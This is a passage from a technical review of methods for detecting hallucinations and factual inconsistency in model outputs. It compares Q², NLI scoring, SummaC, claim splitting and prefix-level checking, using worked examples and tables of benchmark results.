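The same reversal may have affected Kulkarni and colleagues' HaluEval results. Knowledge-BERTScore had PR-AUCs of 0.83 for question answering and 0.61 for dialogue. These are close to the ROC AUCs of 0.82 and 0.64 that Faujdar and Kadvani obtained with BERTScore by deliberately treating *more* similarity as a sign of hallucination. If Kulkarni and colleagues read Q² in the same direction, its high score on question answering would mean it rated wrong answers above right ones. The published figures do not rule this out, so all the Q² results from this study need replication. The evidence from the NLI detector is firmer because Faujdar and Kadvani state which direction they used.

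### Personal remarks and small talk

*TRUE* examined 180 examples that at least one of its three best metrics had misjudged. The sample included 62 dialogue replies, and in 10 of these the problem was a personal statement. One speaker claims never to have heard of stamps and then correctly explains the word "philately". Another correctly reports that a gradual increase in exercise can help some patients, then adds "so I'm going to try that for now". Both NLI metrics flagged the second reply, probably because of the ending.

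The figure of 10 in 62 applies to difficult cases, not ordinary replies. Wrong human labels were a bigger problem in the full sample, affecting 62 of the 180 examples.

Q² should handle such remarks better than whole-text NLI scoring does, because it discards personal questions. But Honovich and colleagues describe a case in which this filter fails. The reply is "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The source is "Purple is a color intermediate between blue and red." Q² produced two valid questions, one of which was "What is purple?" The reply's answer is "my favorite color", and the source gives a different one. The filter doesn't discard the question because "my" appears only in the answer.

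Honovich and colleagues do not report the score. Suppose that the other question scores 1 and that the source's answer to "What is purple?" is "a color intermediate between blue and red". The verdict then depends on how the NLI model labels the two answers:

| NLI label | Score for "What is purple?" | Score of the reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0 | 0.5 | inconsistent |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.6 | consistent |
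| Entailment | 1 | 1 | consistent |

When the label is neutral, Q² scores the answers by word overlap. The answers have three and seven words and share only "color", so their F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 7) = 0.2. Honovich and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or less as inconsistent, so the reply fails if the label is contradiction. Neutral would be the right label, since a colour between blue and red can be someone's favourite. A third question with a score of 1 would raise the mean to 0.67 even with a contradiction. Averaging hides both errors and harmless remarks in long replies, so short replies are the most likely to cause false alarms.

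A reply with no facts may be wrongly marked inconsistent. Q² found no valid question for about 20% of randomly chosen replies, compared with 6% to 8% of those in its main test. In such cases it falls back on whole-text NLI, which gives a neutral result a score of 0.5. A greeting such as "Hi, how are you?" neither follows from a sentence about asthma nor contradicts it, so it should score 0.5, which counts as inconsistent. Lowering the threshold to just below 0.5 would pass the greeting, but it would also pass any invented claim that reaches the fallback and is labelled neutral.

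*TRUE* and Honovich and colleagues both suggest separating the factual parts of a reply from the rest before scoring. This is difficult. In *DialFact*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of 22,245 conversational claims with evidence from Wikipedia and tried to detect replies that contain no verifiable fact, such as "I haven't been but want to!" Their best method, which added a word-overlap score to the neutral probability of an NLI model trained on dialogue, had an F1 of 39.1% for these replies, compared with 19.2% for guessing.

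Those were simple methods from 2021, and a current language model would probably do better. But people also find the distinction difficult. Annotators agreed only moderately on whether a claim was verifiable, scoring 0.49 where 1 is perfect agreement. Gupta and colleagues found it hard to classify, for example, the claim that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time. Their task was also easier than the one Q² requires, because they sorted whole replies. The reply about purple contains both a fact and an opinion, and the one about stamps has both in a single sentence.

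Scoring each sentence separately is a simpler remedy. On the two dialogue datasets where whole-text NLI did worst in *TRUE*, the sentence-level checker raised ROC AUC from 72.7 to 77.4 and from 77.7 to 84.1. The two checkers use different NLI models, so splitting the text into sentences may account for only part of the gain. Splitting would isolate the opinion about purple, but not the remark about stamps.

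### Pronouns and earlier turns

Many replies make sense only with the conversation that came before. Honovich and colleagues give the example "he won an album of his own in 2015", which no checker can verify without knowing who "he" is. Q² often generates poor questions from such replies, and those questions fail its checks. In preliminary experiments, adding a program that works out what pronouns refer to let Q² find valid questions for more replies, but Honovich and colleagues report no accuracy figures.

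Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, counted pronouns in 42.1% of the claims in DialFact. They also tested whether replacing a pronoun with the name it stands for helps an NLI model. One program proposes names from the earlier turns, a language model picks one, and a formula decides whether to accept the rewritten claim:

score = 0.4e + 0.2s + 0.4(1 − c)

An NLI model compares the original claim, together with its conversation, against the rewritten claim in both directions. *e* is the lower of the two entailment probabilities, *c* is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and *s* is the similarity of the two claims. If the score is below 0.7, the system keeps the original claim. It accepted the rewritten claim for 46.6% of the test claims.

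The table gives the F1 for each label when the NLI model received the correct evidence:

| Version of the claim | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.1 | 76.8 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| Pronouns replaced | 47.6 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Pronouns replaced only if the score is at least 0.7 | 50.6 | 76.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Whole claim rewritten by a language model | 42.8 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 56.9 |

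Selective replacement mostly helped with supported claims, which cause the false alarms. But F1 was still much lower on supported claims than on refuted ones, so pronouns explain only part of the difficulty. Rewriting the whole claim in one step made results worse, although the model used, Qwen2.5 14B, is small and dates from 2024.

Replacing a pronoun with the wrong name can do more harm than leaving the pronoun in place. When the system had to find its own evidence, replacing pronouns without the check reduced the F1 for refuted claims from 16.0 to 9.6. Park and Zubiaga also cite a 2023 study by Chamoun and colleagues in which replacing pronouns helped a system find the right documents but slightly lowered the accuracy of its verdicts.

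Giving the NLI model the earlier turns directly has its own drawbacks. Park and Zubiaga put the last two turns in the hypothesis, in front of the claim. The evidence rarely entails what the other speaker has just said, which may partly explain the low F1 on supported claims. Faujdar and Kadvani instead put up to 200 characters of the conversation in the premise, but this could make a reply that repeats a user's mistake appear supported.

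Leaving out the earlier turns may reduce accuracy only slightly when the evidence is already known. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the best model was 69.2% accurate with the last two turns and 68.1% accurate without them. The evidence is usually about the person or thing that a pronoun in the claim refers to, so the model can often guess the reference. Earlier turns helped much more with finding the evidence, raising the share of claims for which the search found a relevant document from 60.8% to 75.0%.

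### Where Q² did better than whole-text NLI

The main evidence in favour of Q² comes from the three dialogue datasets in *TRUE*. The table gives ROC AUC multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Q² | Whole-text NLI | Sentence-level NLI | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies labelled for the original Q² tests | 80.9 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| DialFact | 86.1 | 77.7 | 84.1 | 72.3 |
| BEGIN (earlier version) | 79.7 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 86.4 |

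Q² was the best single metric on the first two datasets, with a statistically significant lead over the runner-up on both. On BEGIN, whole-text NLI did better than Q², but plain word overlap did better than either. This earlier version of BEGIN contains single sentences from two systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. The consistent sentences have an average word-overlap F1 of 0.55 with their source, compared with 0.21 for the inconsistent ones. Because counting shared words works so well on this dataset, its results are weak evidence about whether Q² or NLI is better at harder cases.

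The other two datasets favour Q² in some ways. The annotators of the first dataset skipped consistent small talk, for which Q² often has no valid question. *TRUE* used only verifiable claims from DialFact, which excludes purely personal replies.

The way DialFact's claims were selected may also put NLI models at a disadvantage, but this probably explains little of Q²'s lead over whole-text NLI. Gupta and colleagues generated some of the claims automatically, scored them with four classifiers similar to NLI models, and kept those on which the classifiers were least certain. These claims make up only about a third of the DialFact data behind the table, where Q² leads by 8.4 points. They make up almost half of DialFact's test data, but Q²'s lead there was only slightly larger, at 9.1 points.

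Model size does not explain the lead either, because *TRUE* used equally large models for both methods. Kulkarni and colleagues cite the original version of Q² and mention no larger models, so they probably used its much smaller models. This could explain part of the difference between their results and those of *TRUE*, but not the scores below chance.

The form of the source may also matter. In *TRUE*, the dialogue sources are short passages of ordinary prose, averaging 23 to 26 words. The knowledge in OpenDialKG comes from a graph. If HaluEval presents it as a string of links, such as a film's title followed by "directed by" and a name, it differs from the sentences that NLI and question-answering models learned from. None of these studies compares the same facts in both forms, so the effect is unknown.

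The HaluEval and *TRUE* results are easy to reconcile, because Q² can rank factual replies well against a short passage and still raise many false alarms when replies contain opinions or go beyond their source. The results on Wizard of Wikipedia conflict more seriously. *TRUE* and Dziri and colleagues both found that Q² gives supported replies higher scores, while the figures of Kulkarni and colleagues imply the opposite. A reversed score would explain this conflict, but differences between the two versions of BEGIN can't, because Dziri and colleagues used the same version as Kulkarni and colleagues.

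### Training on dialogue

Another possible remedy is to train a classifier on conversations. *FaithDial* (2022) edited hallucinated replies from Wizard of Wikipedia to make them faithful to their source. The resulting dataset can teach a classifier, such as the paper's Critic, to distinguish faithful from hallucinated replies. Training on it raised F1 on BEGIN by 12.8 points compared with training on earlier dialogue-coherence datasets.

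In tests by Kulkarni and colleagues, the Critic did well only on the dataset it was trained on. On the Wizard of Wikipedia part of BEGIN, it caught about 81% of hallucinated replies and wrongly flagged 13% of faithful ones. Its weighted F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.47 for flagging nearly every reply. On the CMU-DoG part, it flagged 2,843 of 2,950 replies, and its weighted F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.75 for flagging nearly every reply. On the Topical-Chat part, both scores were 0.74.

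The Critic failed on HaluEval, with a weighted F1 of 0.49. It flagged 8,686 of 10,000 dialogue replies, including 81% of the correct ones. Some of those flags may be right, since nobody checked the correct replies against the knowledge. But the LLM judge flagged only 42% of the correct replies while catching nearly as many hallucinations, so unsupported content in those replies cannot fully explain the Critic's result. The Critic may have learned how faithful replies in Wizard of Wikipedia usually look and flagged replies that looked different.

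The kind of dialogue data matters too. Gupta and colleagues gave classifiers the correct evidence and compared them on DialFact's three labels, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contradictions between turns of a conversation | 37.8% |
| Dialogue NLI (statements about a speaker's persona) | 43.3% |
| FEVER and VitaminC (formal claims about Wikipedia) | 57.6% |
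| FEVER claims reworded in a conversational style | 63.5% |
| The reworded claims plus altered replies from Wizard of Wikipedia | 69.2% |

Training models to spot when speakers contradict themselves hardly helped them check facts. Training on formal claims from Wikipedia helped more, even though these contain no conversation, and the best data combined factual claims with conversational language. For the last row, Gupta and colleagues made training examples by negating replies, swapping names and pairing replies with unrelated evidence. They had used some of the same methods to generate test claims, which could have given the model an unfair advantage. But the extra training raised scores more on claims written by people (from 64.7% to 74.2%) than on generated ones (from 61.3% to 63.9%), so the model did not simply learn to recognise the alterations.

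DialFact also comes from Wizard of Wikipedia, so the best model, like the Critic, was trained and tested on conversations from the same source. Before using such a classifier, a company should test it on a labelled sample of its own chatbot's replies, including greetings and opinions, and count how many acceptable replies it flags.

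## Small errors in long texts

One false detail barely changes the score of a long text that is otherwise correct, so the checker can miss it. Short replies have the opposite problem, because one harmless remark can lower the score enough to cause a false alarm.

Suppose a checker scores each sentence of a ten-sentence summary by its entailment probability. Nine correct sentences score 0.95 each, and one with a wrong date scores 0.05. The mean is

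(9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86

so the summary passes at any ordinary threshold. It even ranks above a fully correct summary whose sentences all score 0.85.

The minimum, 0.05, exposes the error however long the text is. It also fits the strict definition of consistency. But with this rule, a single mistake by the NLI model is enough to flag a correct text. If each supported sentence passes 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten pass is

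0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so 40% of correct ten-sentence summaries would cause a false alarm. With twenty sentences the figure is 64%. To keep false alarms at 5% for ten sentences, the NLI model would have to pass 99.5% of supported sentences. In practice, mistakes probably cluster in the same texts, which would make false alarms somewhat rarer than this.

### SummaC: comparing sentence by sentence

Whole-text NLI scoring doesn't average anything explicitly, but it can hide errors in the same way. Laban and colleagues give an example with four source sentences and three summary sentences. The source doesn't support the third summary sentence, yet an NLI model gave the summary as a whole an entailment probability of 0.91. Their method, SummaC, works on smaller pieces:

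1. A program splits the source and the output into sentences.
2. An NLI model compares every source sentence (as premise) with every output sentence (as hypothesis). The entailment probabilities form a matrix.
3. For each output sentence, SummaC keeps the highest probability, which comes from the source sentence that supports it best.
4. The mean of these maxima is the score.

For the example, the matrix is:

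| | Output sentence 1 | Output sentence 2 | Output sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The mean of the last row is 0.67, and without the third sentence it would be 0.985. The user can also see from the matrix which sentence lacks support. But if the summary had nine well-supported sentences instead of two, the same error would lower the mean only to about 0.89.

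The maximum has a weakness too, since one mistaken comparison can make an unsupported sentence look supported. A trained variant of SummaC therefore uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges. With only five ranges, the first column above would become 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A small convolutional layer, trained on 10,000 artificial examples, turns the counts for each output sentence into a score, and the variant averages these scores.

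The trained variant raised average balanced accuracy on the six summary datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%. Accuracy rose by 8 points on one dataset and fell by almost 6 on another. In *TRUE*, the simpler version did better. The trained variant is also harder to interpret, because a reader can no longer trace a low score to particular source sentences.

How much splitting helps depends on the NLI model. This table gives the balanced accuracy of the simpler version:

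| Source | Output | NLI model trained on MultiNLI | NLI model trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Whole | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both texts improved the weaker model's score by 14 points but did not improve the stronger model's. The stronger model did best when it compared each output sentence with the entire source.

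Laban and colleagues also tried the minimum in place of the mean, which lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%. This is weak evidence about long texts, because summaries in these datasets usually have three sentences or fewer. Some have only one, in which case the two rules give the same score. Even using only the best-supported sentence's score, which ignores errors in all the others, gave 69.1% accuracy.

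Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, adjust the sentence scores before combining them. They analysed how the clauses in summaries of long documents depend on one another, and found that sentences with errors tended to be less central to that structure. Their formula raises each score *s* to a power:

adjusted score = s^(1 + average centrality − centrality of the sentence)

A score of 0.80 falls to 0.75 if the sentence is 0.3 less central than average. A further adjustment lowers the scores of complex sentences. The method improved results on several benchmarks, but it can't lower the mean enough to expose the error in the example with the wrong date. The sentence containing that date already scores 0.05, so lowering its score to zero would reduce the mean by only 0.005.

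For a human editor, separate sentence scores may be more useful than a combined score. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scored text by how much its probability under a language model drops when the source is removed. This isn't an NLI score, but it can also be calculated for each sentence or for the whole answer. On three benchmarks, sentence scores identified unsupported sentences better than a whole-answer score did, with ROC AUC higher by 0.033 to 0.071. A tool could show the editor the lowest-scoring sentences.

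### Support spread over several sentences

SummaC assumes that one source sentence is enough to support each output sentence. Suppose a source contains the sentences "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" and "Merck makes the vaccine". The output "In 2019 the FDA approved an Ebola vaccine made by Merck" is consistent, but neither source sentence entails it. The second source sentence is also ambiguous when read alone, because "the vaccine" could be any vaccine. Both problems lower the scores of consistent output sentences.

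Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, measured how much context matters. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and added none, one or two of the neighbouring sentences on each side. They compared SummaC with AlignScore, a checker trained on 4.7 million examples from NLI and six other tasks. The average scores were:

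| Documents | Metric | No neighbours | One on each side | Two on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Court judgments | SummaC | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Science fiction stories | AlignScore | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Science fiction stories | SummaC | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Experts wrote the story summaries, so scores near 0.10 are implausibly low. Adding context raised AlignScore's scores sharply but barely changed SummaC's, probably because SummaC splits the retrieved passage back into single sentences. The neighbouring sentences then only add candidates for the maximum score.

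Nobody labelled these summaries for consistency. Extra context might also raise the scores of inconsistent summaries, so the increase doesn't prove that AlignScore became more accurate.

Broad claims that resemble many parts of the document also scored lower in the court judgments and stories. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that the evidence for such claims is scattered. In a third dataset, based on computer science papers, many metrics scored such claims higher, perhaps because several papers repeat the same claim.

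### Sources that are too long

Keeping the source whole avoids these problems only if the NLI model can process all of it. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani ran their NLI detector on 2,000 summaries from HaluEval, in which a hallucinated summary is typically long and correct apart from a subtle change. The median source has 3,458 characters, but their standard setup gave the model only the first 800. They then tried other limits, and finally split the source into 800-character chunks and compared every summary sentence with every chunk.

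| Source text used | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Chunks, minimum over summary sentences | 0.633 |
| Chunks, mean over summary sentences | 0.683 |

Giving the model more text helped up to 1,600 characters. At 3,200 characters, the median input was 629 tokens, above the model's configured limit of 512, and its judgments got worse. Splitting the text into chunks and averaging their scores gave the best result, 0.683, but needed about twenty times as many NLI comparisons. That result is still well below the 0.795 that the same NLI model reached on question answering.

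The mean beat the minimum here even though the inconsistent summaries typically contain a single small error, probably because, as in the opening example, the NLI model misjudges too many correct sentences for the minimum to be reliable. The minimum had a higher F1 (0.648 against 0.623), which Faujdar and Kadvani take as a sign that it is more sensitive. But about 49% of the summaries are hallucinated, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of about 0.66, higher than either.

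*TRUE* also found that all three leading metrics, including SummaC, did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens. The decline was moderate, since whole-text NLI and Q² still had ROC AUCs above 0.825 on the longest sources, those over 500 tokens. Both used models with 11 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as Faujdar and Kadvani's. Length may not be the only cause, because the long sources are mostly news articles with summaries, while the short ones come from other tasks.

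Models that accept longer inputs make splitting the source into chunks less necessary. *LettuceDetect* (2025), for example, builds its hallucination detector on ModernBERT, an encoder suited to long texts. Bouke compared checkers that received one chunk of the source at a time with checkers that received all of it. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers and summaries with human labels, one checker that received the full source was more accurate than those that received it in chunks.

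But a model that can accept a long text may still miss a single error in one. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o add an invented sentence to some summaries of book chapters and rewrite a sentence in others to contradict the original. The chapters averaged 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. In the test set, 52% of the summaries were altered, so random flags would be right 52% of the time.

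AlignScore's flags were right 50% of the time. Longformer, an encoder designed for long documents, did no better (48%), although Liu and colleagues had trained it on 5,653 examples of this task. They report a balanced accuracy of 67% for their own model, which combines separately encoded chunks. However, that model's published precision and recall imply only about 53%, so its advantage is doubtful. The labels are also uncertain, because nobody checked whether the unaltered summaries were fully consistent with their chapters.

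### Splitting sentences into claims

Sentences can also be too large a unit. In an example from *TRUE*, the source reports that French police interviewed the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife Penelope over claims that she was paid for fake work. According to the output, the claims were that "she worked illegally". The output is a single sentence and the rest of it is correct, so splitting the text into sentences doesn't isolate the error. Q² gave the output a high score because most of its questions had the same answer in both texts. If four out of five questions matched, for instance, the score would be 0.8.

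A finer method is to have a language model rewrite the output as a list of short claims:

- François Fillon is a French presidential candidate.
- Police have questioned Fillon.
- Police have questioned his wife Penelope.
- The questions were about claims that she worked illegally.

An NLI model then checks each claim. The error is now in a separate claim, where correct details can't mask it. But the model still has to recognise that fake work is not the same as illegal work, and Kang and colleagues found that single facts are not always easier for it to judge. The checker also needs a rule for combining the scores. If the first three claims score 0.95 and the last scores 0.05, the mean is 0.73.

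Oukelmoun and colleagues use a rule between the mean and the minimum. Their checker, HallDetect, divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which gives 31 pieces of different sizes. Each claim's score is its highest entailment minus its highest contradiction probability, and the checker takes the geometric mean of these scores:

S = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

It flags the output if S is below 0.5, and it sets S to zero if any claim scores zero or less. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, S is 0.71, while the ordinary mean is 0.86.

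This rule catches contradicted claims in outputs of any length, but it treats unsupported claims erratically. With the invented probabilities used earlier for "Merck makes the vaccine", the score is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. If the output's other nine claims each score 0.95, S is 0.60 and the output passes. If the two probabilities were swapped, the score would be −0.01 and the checker would flag the output. In tests with small language models compressed to run on consumer hardware, HallDetect did better than comparable methods on three of four benchmarks.

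Other measurements of claim splitting are less favourable. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model, split each claim into two to four facts and accepted the claim only if every fact passed. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, but cost two to four times as much. *DecMetrics* (2025) found a slight drop in accuracy and attributed it to the same rule, because splitting produces minor facts that are hard to verify and a single failure is enough to reject the claim.

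The evidence has to be split along with the claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own matching evidence, but the gain disappeared when every part came with the evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, splitting claims without matching evidence to each part lowered F1 by 0.07.

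Splitting a text into claims adds some errors of its own. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 others made no sense out of context, for example because they contained a pronoun. These problems affected only about 3% of the claims, but they averaged almost one per response. Under a minimum rule, one problem can be enough to reject a correct text.

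Some claims also remain too large. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes multi-part claims that the checker accepted because the evidence supported one part. Asking a language model to repair such claims can help, but according to *CREDENCE* (2026), the repair sometimes creates new compound claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) points out that a fixed splitting rule also works poorly when some sentences contain many more facts than others.

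Claim splitting did not solve the problem of long sources either. On the book chapters, Liu and colleagues tested RefChecker, which uses a language model both to extract claims and to check them. With GPT-4o mini, its balanced accuracy was 54%, compared with 57% when the same model checked the whole summary at once. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

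### Checking a text while it is being written

The methods described so far check finished texts. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) checks a text as a language model writes it, so it can catch an error before correct sentences surround it.

An unfinished sentence may not state anything yet, so checking one requires a new definition of entailment. Harary and colleagues count the beginning of a text, or *prefix*, as entailed if the source entails at least one sensible completion of it. The Ebola source therefore entails the prefix "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in", but once "2021" is added, it no longer entails any sensible completion.

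To train and test a model on this task, Harary and colleagues used texts with marked errors. Every prefix that ends before the first error counts as entailed, and every prefix that includes the whole error does not. Their model, MiniTruePrefixes, has one billion parameters. The table gives its F1 for detecting inconsistent prefixes:

| Test set | Flag everything | MiniCheck | MiniTruePrefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
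| SummEdits (50% inconsistent) | 66.7 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| RAGTruth (8% inconsistent) | 14.4 | 33.3 | 47.6 |

Early detection is still difficult. When the prefix covered less than a third of its sentence, the model trained on prefixes reached an F1 of only 27.0, compared with 4.9 for the same model without that training.

Harary and colleagues then used MiniTruePrefixes to guide a language model. At each step, it scores the text so far together with each likely next token. If the entailment probability *p* is below 0.5, the program adds a penalty to the token's logit, the raw number from which the language model computes the token's probability:

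penalty = λ × log(p / (1 − p))

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, the penalty cuts the token's weight to a ninth of its original value. In one example, the language model was about to give a former goalkeeper the first name Jeremy, and the penalty led it to choose the correct name, Nicky.

On BBC articles, this guidance raised the share of supported summary sentences from 76.2% to 82.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 81.5% without guidance. Generation took 1.4 to 2.9 times as long with guidance. With the smallest model, this approach took 5 seconds per summary, while an earlier one that completes a whole summary for every candidate token before checking it took 114 seconds.

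A larger version of MiniCheck classified sentences as supported or unsupported. It is also an entailment model, so it may miss some of the same errors as MiniTruePrefixes. GPT-4.1's ratings also rose for every Llama model, but on a second set of news articles the gains for the two larger models were very small.

The method needs access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide. It also has little effect once the text contains an error, because every continuation then includes that error and should receive a similar penalty.

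Harary and colleagues examined 30 inconsistent prefixes that MiniTruePrefixes had accepted. Only one was too short or ambiguous to judge, so unfinished sentences are not the main cause of the remaining mistakes. Ten of the prefixes shared many words or structures with the source, and Falke and colleagues suspected that such overlap also misled the first NLI checkers.

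## Errors of implication, attribution and detail

An NLI model can also miss an error when the source and the output are one sentence each, so that no scores are averaged and no text is truncated. In an example from *TRUE*, the source states that "philately" is the English version of the French word "philatélie", which Georges Herpin coined in 1864. The output calls philately "a french word coined by george herpin". This is inconsistent with the source because Herpin coined the French word, not the English one, but the study's three best metrics all misjudged it. Every important word in the output appears in the source, and only the relation between the words is wrong.

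The study analysed 180 misjudged examples by hand and found subtle inconsistencies in 21. The 180 also include false alarms and wrong labels, so subtle errors make up a larger share of the genuine misses than of the full 180. The 21 are mixed, though, and include the summary about François Fillon, where Q² missed the error partly because of averaging.

### Plausible inferences

People in conversation leave out what both sides already know, and a summariser may fill the gap with a guess. In one dialogue, Peyton repeatedly asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." A language model's summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. That is a reasonable guess, but people also call their partners "honey". By the strict standard, the claim is unsupported and the correct NLI label is neutral.

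Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call this a *circumstantial inference*, a conclusion supported by circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation. Two linguists marked the inconsistent passages in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, and one of the researchers then sorted the errors by type. About 38% of the two models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. Logical errors, such as a wrong verb or a wrong order of events, made up 17% of the two models' errors and over half of BART's.

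GPT-4 made fewer errors than the older summarisers, although about 23% of its summaries contained an error. Both language models are from 2023, so these rates are probably out of date. The change in the kind of error matters more for checkers, because a checker developed on older summaries would have had almost no examples of circumstantial inference.

The NLI metrics in the study did no better than guessing. SummaC's balanced accuracy was 49.7% on the language models' summaries and 43.3% on those of the older systems. A single ChatGPT prompt reached 60.3% on the language models' summaries. This rose to 70.3% when ChatGPT was given a separate prompt and a few examples for each type of error, then verified what it had found. These figures cover all types of error, but Ferracane and colleagues report that the separate prompts helped most clearly with circumstantial inferences.

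An accuracy below 50% is odd for a metric whose threshold the researchers had tuned. The reason may be that they counted summaries scoring above the threshold as inconsistent, as the paper describes, although high scores from SummaC and QAFactEval indicate consistency. If their code did this, the real accuracy is 100% minus the published figure. SummaC's accuracy on the language models' summaries would barely change, from 49.7% to 50.3%, but QAFactEval's would rise from 39.8% to 60.2%, level with the single ChatGPT prompt.

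*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how an NLI model classifies inferences. Two language models listed the stated and implied facts in 30 short English texts, half from SocialIQA, a dataset of social situations, and half from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. University students and crowd workers then judged whether each fact was stated in the text, deducible from it or wrong. Finally, an NLI model trained on MultiNLI took the text as premise and each fact, turned into a short sentence, as hypothesis. The table shows how often it predicted entailment.

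| Texts and language model | Stated | Deducible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, GPT-4o mini | 97% | 72% | 64% |
| COPA, Mistral Large 2 | 97% | 39% | 18% |
| SocialIQA, GPT-4o mini | 95% | 58% | 86% |
| SocialIQA, Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 17% | 0% |

The NLI model nearly always accepted stated facts, but its acceptance rate for deducible ones varied from 17% to 72%, so a user could not predict whether a plausible inference would pass. "Deducible" covers both conclusions that must be true and conclusions that are merely likely, and only the likely ones should fail a strict check, so the middle column is not an error rate.

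The figures for wrong facts are less reliable because there were so few wrong facts. A rate of 64% would fit 7 facts out of 11, and 86% would fit 6 out of 7. The figures still show that the NLI model sometimes accepted facts that most people rejected.

Inferences can also cause false alarms. Kang and colleagues list four kinds of case that are hard for both annotators and NLI models: inferred facts, subjective claims, small differences in wording and claims that depend on time. Their example of an inferred fact is a biography that calls Alessandro Del Piero a former professional footballer and a forward. The passage they quote from Wikipedia reports only that Maldini, the national coach, appointed Del Piero as the main forward. It is sound to infer that Del Piero was a forward, but a model that fails to do so will treat a supported claim as unsupported. Their example of a subjective claim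 is that many people regard Frida Kahlo as the most influential painter of the 20th century, which no list of facts can settle. They do not count how often each kind occurred.

### Accusations, beliefs and forecasts

Several of the wrong facts in the study by De Santis and colleagues have the same structure. In one case, the text reads "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing", and a language model extracted the fact "girl steals". An accusation may be false, so the correct label is neutral, but the NLI model chose entailment. The language model had made the same mistake when it extracted the fact.

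In another text, Kai wants Robin to like an outfit, and Robin says she loves it when Kai asks for her opinion. The NLI model gave "Robin loves outfit" a high entailment probability, although the text suggests that Robin was only being polite. The third example involves an expectation rather than speech. The model treated "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip" as entailing that the man experienced cold weather.

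A claim may repeat a clause from the source but drop the verb that governs it. Whether the source entails the claim depends on that verb. "The manager proved that the girl stole" entails that she stole, but "The manager suspected that the girl stole" does not. A model that mainly checks whether the source and the claim both mention the girl and the stealing will return the same label for either source sentence.

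Q² can make the same mistake if its answering model overlooks the verb, for example when one text has "rejected" and the other has "approved". Splitting an output into smaller claims does not help, because "The girl stole" cannot be split further.

In a news summary or a company report, stating a forecast as fact can be worse than getting a date wrong. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) includes this error in a benchmark of 519 claims, most of them with a planted error. One of its nine ways to create an error is to change a sentence like "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". The benchmark counts these errors together with other wrong verbs. GPT-4o correctly identified 80% of the errors in this group and GPT-5 64%, but there is no separate figure for forecasts and none for NLI scorers.

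Whether a claim is correct can also depend on the date. Kang and colleagues quote a biography that calls Michelle Bachelet the current president of Chile. The Wikipedia article gives her two terms as 2006–2010 and 2014–2018. To reject the claim, a checker needs today's date as well as the article, because it must establish that the second term has ended.

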